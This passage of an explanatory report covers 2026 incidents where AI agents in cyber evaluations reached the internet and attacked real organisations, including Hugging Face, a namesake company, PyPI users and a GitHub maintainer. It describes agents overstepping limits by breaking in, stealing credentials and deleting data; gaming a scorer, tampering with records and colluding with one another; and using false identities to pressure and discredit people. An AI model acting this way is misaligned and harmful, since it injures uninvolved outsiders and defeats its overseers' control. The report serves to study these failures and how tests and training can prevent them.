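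Later on 12 July, an agent working from the Modal container used a stolen signing key to forge a Hugging Face token. It then downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file, the kind of material the agents had been looking for, from a user's account. At 17:28 a copy reached OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory.

The intrusion continued anyway. The agents had taken a key for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved computers join the company's internal network from outside. At 22:59 they enrolled the Modal container in the VPN, which gave it a way around the network restrictions on the company's source code. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the container had no direct network path to the company's cluster, but that describes the situation when the intrusion began, before the container joined the VPN. By early on 13 July, agents had downloaded four private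 code repositories. They also changed a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which set off an automatic test run. They did not merge the change, so it reached no released software, which is consistent with Hugging Face's finding that its published packages and container images were clean.

### The two companies' figures

Most of the apparent conflicts between Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts arise because Hugging Face counted actions, while OpenAI counted machines, credentials and repositories from its own records. Hugging Face retrieved agents' logs from the Modal container while it was stopping the intrusion, matched them to its own platform's logs and used an open-weight AI model to decipher most of the encrypted parts. The table puts the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* next to events from OpenAI's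 report.

| Date | Actions recovered by Hugging Face | Main activity according to Hugging Face | Events recorded by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Sandbox escape, setting up control channels | Root access in the Modal customer's container, first upload to Organization 1 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance | Discovery of 14 exposed user tokens |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Movement through clusters and networks | First leaked file, first command on a worker, theft of the VPN key |
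| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code | Access to further clusters, download of the private CyberGym file |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Data theft, keeping access, clean-up | Copying of private repositories, draft code change |

The daily figures add up to 17,613, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600 and sorts into about 6,280 groups. This matches the "more than 17,000" events in its first disclosure. According to Forlini, most of the actions failed, so the total is a better measure of the agents' activity than of the damage. The total is also a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only what it recovered and the agents had other routes that bypassed the Modal container.

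Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent, while InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), a report on the work of Wijk and colleagues, describes roughly 700 that communicated and coordinated. Agents that shared tools, credentials and an outside base would have looked to Hugging Face much like one persistent intruder, though its first disclosure did mention a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The larger figure doesn't show how many agents entered Hugging Face, since an agent could take part just by posting on the message board.

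The length of the intrusion also caused confusion. Dubach explains that Hugging Face corrected its wording to say that the whole recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the activity inside its own systems about two and a half. OpenAI's times support the shorter figure. The first leaked file came at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July.

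Hugging Face also says that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Dubach warns that people easily misread this count as the full extent of the intrusion. The count excludes the company's own property, which included the four repositories, database credentials, tokens for its internal messaging service and dozens of keys for other companies' services. Hugging Face's first disclosure considerably understated this by reporting "several credentials", although the company was still investigating at the time.

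### What each provider could see and stop

The outside organisations played very different roles in these events, so they had different chances to notice or interrupt them. Hugging Face appears in the table twice because the agents misused its users' accounts and also breached its platform.

| Kind of involvement | Example | What the provider could have seen | Control that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
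| Platform breached | Hugging Face's workers and clusters | Workers reading secrets, new containers with access to their hosts, an unfamiliar computer joining the VPN | Separation between workers and clusters, short-lived identities tied to one machine |
| Customer's workload breached | CyberGym application on Modal | Unusual outbound traffic from one customer's container | A login, which only the customer could add to its application |
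| Account misused | Account at Organization 1, tokens of Hugging Face users | Valid logins from new places, uploads unlike the owner's normal ones | Revocation of leaked credentials, tokens that expire quickly |
| Public service merely used | Paste, file-drop and screenshot sites | Bursts of encoded text or odd requests among ordinary traffic | Limits on volume, and rejection of stolen credentials by the final target |

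A compute provider such as Modal is responsible for keeping its tenants, the customers who rent its computers, apart from one another and for protecting the underlying machines. Each tenant is responsible for what its program does and who may use it. By that division, Modal did its part, but its customer did not restrict who could use its program. A provider can still make such mistakes less likely, for example by requiring a login unless the tenant explicitly turns it off, or by limiting what a new application can contact. It is less able to detect abuse once an application is running. This application was meant to run code from outside, so an attack could look to Modal much like heavy use. The customer was better placed to detect abuse because it knew what a CyberGym submission should look like.

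Requiring a login would have denied the agents this base, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. The agents already had Artifactory and the public web tools as relays, and in May other agents had built a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service. Stealing the source code would have been harder, because the agents needed an outside computer where they could install software for the VPN.

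OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, still bears the main responsibility. Schneier asks why the United States isn't charging OpenAI under its computer fraud law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also got out of control. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program onto other people's computers on purpose. Most offences under that law require intent, and OpenAI seems not to have known what its agents were doing.

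Leaked credentials were an easier problem to fix. A company knows what its own tokens look like, so it can search public text for them and cancel any it finds. This would have been easier for Hugging Face on 10 July, because the 14 tokens were in a dataset on its own site. Organization 1 would have had to search paste archives elsewhere. Cancelling the 14 tokens would have slowed the agents down, but it would not have fixed the flaws in the loader. Anyone can sign up for a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset, so an agent could still have reached those flaws from a new account.

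Hugging Face therefore had the best chance of stopping the intrusion, by isolating its workers from its other systems. If the first worker had held no production credentials, the leaked file would have been nearly useless. The stolen access secret would not have given access to so many clusters if each had required its own credential. According to the news site Forkast, Hugging Face has since introduced separate credentials for each cluster, closed both flaws, replaced its credentials and blocked containers from the metadata service, which supplies a cloud machine's temporary credentials.

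Forkast concludes that network controls won't protect a company whose flaw is in its local processing. This is true of the first leaked file, which came back through Hugging Face's normal public interface. But the later steps involved connections to the metadata service, other clusters and the VPN, all of which network controls can block. The security company Elastic calls the path familiar and says its existing detection rules already watch for these kinds of behaviour. Elastic sells those rules, but its description is fair, because attackers ordinarily steal credentials from a compromised worker and use them to reach other clusters, even if the speed here was unusual.

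Short-lived credentials would have helped less than is often assumed while the agents controlled the workers, because the machine credentials they took were already temporary and a program on the worker could request new ones when the old ones expired. Expiry would have mattered more for keys that worked elsewhere, such as the VPN key. If that key had expired within an hour, the agents could not have used it to enroll the Modal container almost 27 hours after stealing it.

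## How did tests built by outside evaluators reach real organisations?

OpenAI's agents had to find unknown software flaws before they could leave their test network. In tests built by the evaluator Irregular, agents didn't need to, because they had a working internet connection that their developers didn't know about. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to break into real organisations' systems. The earliest known case dates from January 2026, and no developer noticed any of the cases before late July.

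Irregular is an Israeli start-up with roughly 45 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, it typically instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack and to do whatever is necessary to succeed. When a task is impossible, Irregular scores the model on the techniques it tries. The company usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on the model awaiting release and at least one other for comparison, so it has little time to read what the agents did.

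### What Anthropic told its models

Anthropic published three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was working in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines Irregular had made for the exercise were simulated, but the model did have internet access. The prompts also didn't list which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag, so a model that came across an unfamiliar website had no instruction to leave it alone.

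The model could reach the internet in different ways across the four challenges. In one, the container it worked in had a direct connection. In another, it found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access. In the remaining two, its target machines were online, and it could route traffic through them. This is a cruder form of the transitive reach problem seen with OpenAI's package proxy. Trying to open a website from the model's starting machine before the runs would have revealed the direct connection but could easily have missed the others.

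### A fictional company with a real namesake

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a web application on the public internet.

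The model downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, 433 by its own count. It read their data, found secrets, deleted a user account and retrieved chat histories, stopping only when the application's server no longer responded. In July, Anthropic reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data, and called this the most serious impact of its three cases. It disclosed the account deletion in September.

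Three other runs of the same challenge ended in attacks on the same company. The model also found signs of earlier visitors, including a user called "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left these signs, which fits Irregular's later statement that several customers' models had attacked this domain.

### A malicious package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another made-up company. Inside the exercise, it found a document with instructions for new employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. No package of that name existed. The model reasoned that if it published one, the fictional company's machines would install it and run its code. Anthropic isn't sure whether Irregular intended this solution but finds it plausible. If so, the exercise needed an imitation of PyPI to be safe, but the model had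 access to the real one.

The model spent most of the run opening a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and most email services wanted a phone number. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and it eventually published three versions of the package.

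Fifteen real systems installed and ran the malicious code. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware, so ordinary programmers may not have been harmed. But one company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model had not targeted this company and had no information that it existed when it published the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another when its session timed out.

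This case differs from the attack on the namesake company because the number of victims depended on who happened to install the package. Better name checks would not have prevented it, and neither would a list of forbidden websites that omitted PyPI, which many legitimate tasks need.

### Two targets that went offline

An internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its task as intended until Irregular's environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model then looked for alternatives and scanned roughly 9,000 targets, including the network addresses around the one it had lost. It mistook the machines it found there for other players' copies of the challenge.

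The systems next to the test target belonged to organisations with no connection to the test. When a target runs on a rented machine, the cloud provider can assign neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers. The model broke into one company's application through an exposed debugging page and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a program's input. It downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. Later, it recognised a real company's name, concluded that the system was outside the exercise and stopped. Anthropic first wrote in its September assessment that the model had broken into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one.

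The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke its target machine by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model identified the task as impossible and tried to end the run with a command. The command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

It also explored its surroundings and found the same route to the internet as the internal research model. On an outside party's machine, it found a password in a file and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, a limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic can't attribute this case to Irregular alone, because a working stop command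 might have ended the run before any of this happened.

### Why one in 23,501 is not a risk estimate

Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified the first three incidents the next day. On 27 July, it notified Irregular and the three organisations affected. It could reach two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or one in 23,501. This figure is not the chance that a cybersecurity test will harm an outsider, because four of the six runs attempted the same challenge and hit the same company, which makes them closer to one event than to four. The count was also too low because the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found the January case in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

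The rate depends even more on how many runs are included. Anthropic counted runs in which it believed the model could have obtained internet access, whatever the task and whether or not the intended target worked. It later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case of similar severity. Seven affected runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, which is almost 3,000 times lower than the first rate even though the models' behaviour was the same.

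Irregular's own figure, fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations", covers yet another group of runs. In all seven of Anthropic's affected runs, the model also lacked its release safeguards and had been told to attack something, so none of the figures measures the risk in ordinary use. A rate limited to runs with an open connection and a target that the model couldn't reach or defeat would be more useful to an evaluator, and would almost certainly be much higher.

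### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says that its models were also told they had no internet access. One of them attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. The model appears to have exploited a basic flaw, and it also found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular has found no impact beyond the site's own data.

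Meta's case became public on 6 August. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, a Reuters report in Shepparton News. Meta has disclosed few details. It confirmed that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, quotes its promise of "a full retrospective once we have all the facts".

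Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google was the last of the four developers to confirm an incident. In September, it said that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July. The dates suggest that Anthropic's search of its own transcripts led to the other three developers learning of their incidents. Without that search, the connection might have stayed open longer.

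### Irregular's explanation

On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any other customers had experienced the problem (The Record, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It gave its own account later that month in a blog post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google did not confirm its case until September.

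The post focuses on the challenge whose company name matched a real domain. Irregular designed it to test whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Its engineers chose a name they believed was fictional, and their background check missed the real domain. In a handful of runs, usually after hundreds of turns, models attacked that domain through the open connection. One model went to another website with a somewhat similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials. Irregular adds that the main victim lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily have exploited it.

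Irregular also says the models' instructions included the internal addresses where they should find the target. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that its prompts did not limit the search, because giving a model an address to start from doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere when it gets stuck.

Irregular makes a wider but less convincing claim that the public disclosures all concern one issue from "a single evaluation scenario" and are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says that each of its incidents came from a different scenario. Only the Opus 4.7 case depended on a shared name, and a different name would not have protected the security company whose scanner ran the PyPI package or the company next to the lost target. Google's confirmation may also conflict with Irregular's account. If Gemini's three targets belonged to three companies, at least one was not one of the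 two websites that Irregular described.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He points out that incidents with the same root cause can still be separate incidents. He also finds three explanations in Irregular's post for the name collision: a human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the test is designed. Irregular's plan to recheck names continuously would directly address only the last. The post omits the total number of incidents and the dates of the corrective work, so outsiders have little to check. The Record says Irregular did not state whether it had notified the victims, but the post says the affected parties were notified.

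Constantin concludes that the cases were largely one problem at one supplier, which is a useful correction to the impression that four developers had independently lost control of their models. But the supplier's mistake doesn't fully explain what happened. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked the network paths itself and monitored the runs as they happened. After looking more closely at the models' reasoning, it also withdrew its initial view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures.

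### A connection that the testers intended

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for security exercises). In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

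In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. It researched the project's maintainers, then used false identities to press one of them to accept the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the proposed code would install malware. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used another false account to try to discredit Demir, but the maintainer refused the change.

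Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The other model involved, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also made a server with attack code reachable from the internet, but the set-up didn't work.

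AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, but the sandbox could not protect people on GitHub from agents that had permission to use the internet.

According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. It did not explain what they were allowed to do with the internet connection. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the permitted scope. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the necessary instructions.

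Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or about one in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's first rate. The two counts are not equivalent, because AISI included actions such as opening accounts with outside services, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Results also differed sharply by model, with nine of the affected runs among the 43 using Mythos 5 and one among the 35 using GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind. Still, Anthropic's figure is clearly a poor guide to the rate to expect on a hard task with an open connection.

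AISI's results also weaken Anthropic's suggestion in July that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had told it that it had internet access. The connection was an intended part of AISI's test, and Mythos 5 still targeted real people. An accurate description of the network may help, but it does not replace control over what the agent can contact.

AISI noticed the problem much sooner. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The monitoring detected the activity because the agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub.

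### Kimi K3 and the answer key

In August, press reports added Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to the list of models that had escaped their tests. This case is much milder, because the model did not hack anyone. The research company Frontier Security was testing it, and The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model went online, copied the benchmark's answer key from GitHub and read the solution.

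eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* explains that the test environment, built with the Inspect framework from Britain's AISI, permitted some outbound traffic, including connections to GitHub. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, a Reuters report, says the model bypassed a sandbox developed by AISI, which makes it sound as if the model defeated AISI's software. Frontier Security called the permitted traffic a leak in the sandbox, while AISI placed the responsibility on Inspect's users. As with Anthropic and Irregular, the test depended on a network setting that one organisation had left to another.

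The table compares these cases with the Hugging Face intrusion. For Meta and Google, the last column shows when Irregular says it told the developers.

| Incident | Who built the environment | Intended access | Actual access | Outsiders affected | When found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Packages through an internal proxy | Internet, through flaws in the proxy | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, holders of accounts at other services | By 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed it |
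| Claude Opus 4.7 and the namesake company | Irregular | No internet | Direct connection | One company, including its users' data | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI | Irregular | No internet | Internet, through credentials in the exercise | 15 systems that ran the package, and one security company's database | 24 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Irregular | No internet | Internet, through the target machines | One company | 24 July 2026 |
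| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Irregular | No internet | Internet, by the same route as the internal research model | One outside party, including one person's data | August 2026 |
| OpenAI model and the matching domain | Irregular | No internet | Open connection | One website | By 29 July 2026, when Irregular notified OpenAI |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | No internet | Open connection | One company | Late July 2026 |
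| Google's Gemini, May 2026 | Irregular | No internet | Open connection | Three company systems | Late July 2026 |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | AISI | Open internet | Open internet | An open-source project's maintainer and other GitHub users, with no confirmed harm | 28 July 2026 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Frontier Security, with AISI's Inspect | Isolation, according to Frontier Security | Some outbound traffic, including GitHub | No known victim | Disclosed in early August 2026 |

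## Why did the models look for a way out?

Break-ins were rare even among the runs in which Anthropic's models might have had internet access, so an open connection alone does not make a model attack strangers. One explanation for the exceptions is that people ran the tests badly. They set tasks that had no solution, made false statements about the network and gave some models no working way to stop. The other explanation is that the models behaved badly, because they had enough information to stop and carried on. The evidence supports both explanations, and each accounts for things that the other can't.

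### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic leaned towards blaming mistakes in how the tests were run. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's account of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic also largely believed the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they thought these were part of the exercise.

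By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It still partly blamed the test design. The models had been falsely told that there was no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real. In one case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

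On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now described the two problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also kept the operational explanation, and still thinks none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

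*Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026), an opinion piece published two weeks later, attributes the break-outs to "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its cases, so it agrees that the models weren't rogue, if "rogue" means having goals of their own. But a model can do serious damage while pursuing only the task it was given.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

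The best evidence for faulty operation comes from ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on in July. Among its 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 (22%) that no model had solved in many attempts. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The two percentages understate the contrast, which is clearer as a rate per task. If agents discussed N tasks in all, 0.93N came from the 198 unsolved ones and 0.07N from the 700 that some model had solved. The chance that agents discussed a given task was therefore 0.93N/198 in the unsolved group and 0.07N/700 in the solved group. N cancels when one rate is divided by the other:

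(0.93 × 700) / (0.07 × 198) = 651 / 13.86 ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. Because the 93% figure is rounded, the true ratio could be from 44 to 51.

The ratio doesn't prove that hopeless tasks sent agents looking for a way out, because an agent stops when it solves its task, while one that is stuck has more time to come across the board. But that extra time is probably a large part of how hopeless tasks cause harm. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part at higher reasoning effort, meaning they could spend more text on thinking. It had set reasoning effort far above what its customers can use, to measure the most its models could do.

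A task that no model has solved is also not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's makers that 30 to 40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the intended flaw. This is more than the 198 tasks that no model had solved. Both figures can be right if models sometimes captured a flag through a different flaw, and OpenAI's set-up did not check which flaw they had used.

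The agents believed that the missing check existed. Their instructions said that only the intended flaw would count. Within hours of setting up their board, they worked out how to compute the flag for any task from public information, but they expected a second scorer to read the record of their run and reject a computed flag. No such scorer existed, and they could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent the next days trying to learn how the scorer they imagined worked and how to deceive it, including by tampering with their own records. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or the records of other runs. The investigators did not check the individual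 classifications, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

The agents understood the rule they ignored, so faulty operation doesn't explain why they ignored it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, and many wrote that it was out of scope. One agent noted this and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The rule against other routes to the flag seems to have made the agents work harder at hiding their shortcuts, but they didn't give them up.

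### Cooperation that nobody had planned

The agent's mention of "peers" suggests a further cause. Wijk and colleagues, who worked for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched ever used the board. Agents that were well established there when the attack began were the most likely to join. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, over 90% took part.

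Many agents acted against their own interest as test-takers. Those that had little budget left, or thought they had already spoiled their score, agreed to risky experiments that could end their runs but might help the others learn about the scorer. Recruiters pressed them to keep their promises. The others persuaded one agent that still had a very large budget to finish early. It reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

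OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. It teaches its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that the habit of cooperating carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, agents found notes that other agents had left in shared infrastructure, concluded that they were not alone and began to exchange information. Training then rewarded this behaviour. In one of the training runs for the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to agents that should not have had it, rose sharply.

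The agents occasionally restrained one another. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. Some agents regarded the board as the authority to consult.

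### What training rewarded

Both companies train their models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, and rewards for success make it more likely to repeat whatever it did. Reward hacking means getting the reward in a way the designers did not intend. If a training task is broken, hacking may be the only way to get any reward, so the model learns to look for gaps in its environment.

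OpenAI found such cases when it reviewed the training of the model behind most of the July activity. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could only query from outside. It found a flaw that let it reach the original library, copied the library and received full reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp through an interface with no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. Such probing became more frequent in one of the training runs OpenAI examined.

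These reviews show what happened during training, but they can't separate the effect of broken tasks from everything else the model was learning. An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to isolating that effect. The company trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' infrastructure. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The before-and-after comparison strongly suggests that the flawed environments caused the behaviour.

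*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's research post on the experiment, reports unauthorised attacks, tampering with rewards and attempts to evade monitoring, but no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research or a pursuit of reward beyond the current task. This fits the July agents, whose extreme efforts were all aimed at a test score. Some support also comes from outside Anthropic's production training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of Britain's AISI followed up a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ones. They found the effect only in part.

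Training a model only on faulty environments exaggerates normal practice, but such faults are common. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

Reward hacking still doesn't fully explain Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes, but the rate did not rise as training went on, so the training was apparently not rewarding it. The company found no single root cause. One plausible contributor is that many training tasks really are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing large numbers of passwords, by saying that the website was fake. It was right each time, so these episodes prepared it poorly for a test in which the website is real.

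Anthropic did identify one mistake. It had built early versions of training tasks in which the model faced a genuine obstacle and was rewarded for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, mainly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-finished Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, from 1 to 10 (worst), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

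### Rerunning the incidents with changed evidence

Anthropic used resampling to find out what might have stopped its models. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in an incident's transcript, edited what it had just seen and counted how often it still took the harmful step. The method doesn't rely on the model to report its motives honestly. The table shows the most informative results.

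| Model and incident | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing a malicious package | Technical signs that the system is real | It says the target may be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but proceeds in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5, same incident | One line stating that the host is live on the public internet | It never continues by the original route, but looks for a simulated alternative in 22% |
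| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | Reminder of the permitted scope in the latest message | It stops in 90%, compared with none without a reminder |
| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stops in 40% |
| Internal research model, after losing its target | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | It gives up in every rerun within four turns |
| Internal research model, while debating whether the internet is real | The same permission | It gives up in 40% within ten turns |
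| Opus 4.7, on finding the namesake company | Registration record of a long-established business | It acts against the site in 67%, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7, same incident | Banner on the site forbidding access | It acts against the site in 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7, same incident | Note from the operator forbidding access | It leaves the site alone in every rerun |

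The three models needed different interventions. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission, so more evidence that the company was real didn't help, while a clear refusal of permission did. The internal research model mostly needed a way to quit. In the actual incident, it stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases, so the victim seems to have been lucky.

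Mythos 5 is the most worrying of the three because it became far more willing to say that the target might be real without becoming any more careful. Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model in the incident had clearly said this of 1% of them. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since the testers had told the model in the incident that it had no internet access. But that statement can't explain how the model's answers changed over time when researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions could affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that they could. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none, even though the evidence that the internet was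 real had only grown.

It is still unclear whether the model was deceiving itself or its testers. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal state directly, and found hints of unspoken doubt in 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false readings.

### What the replications can and can't show

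A rerun includes everything the model has already done, including its bad decisions, so Anthropic also built new scenarios from scratch. In these, an automated auditor run by a language model simulated the outside world. In one set, the model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

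Anthropic presents this as an improvement, which is true only compared with Mythos 5. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%. The evidence of improvement is more convincing in a second set of scenarios, which used ordinary programming and data tasks that no model could finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. The rate of attempted crossings was 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. These tasks had nothing to do with hacking, so some models try to cross boundaries even when they haven't been told to attack anything.

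In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face intrusion, none of Anthropic's production models, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic deliberately made the flaws easy to exploit, so the test measured willingness more than skill. The results support the link between reward hacking and attacks, but a single rate can't describe a model that does harm in 82% of runs in one scenario and none in another.

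A simulation can't reveal what a model would do in a situation it accepts as real. In every run with severe harm, the model had described something in its surroundings as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the rest it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. It was right that it was dealing with a simulation. A well-behaved model might also attack a target that it correctly recognises as a prop, so the test can't show whether a model judged the situation well or was making an excuse. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflates the rates, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions occur in ordinary use. The comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

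### "You should not" and "you do not have"

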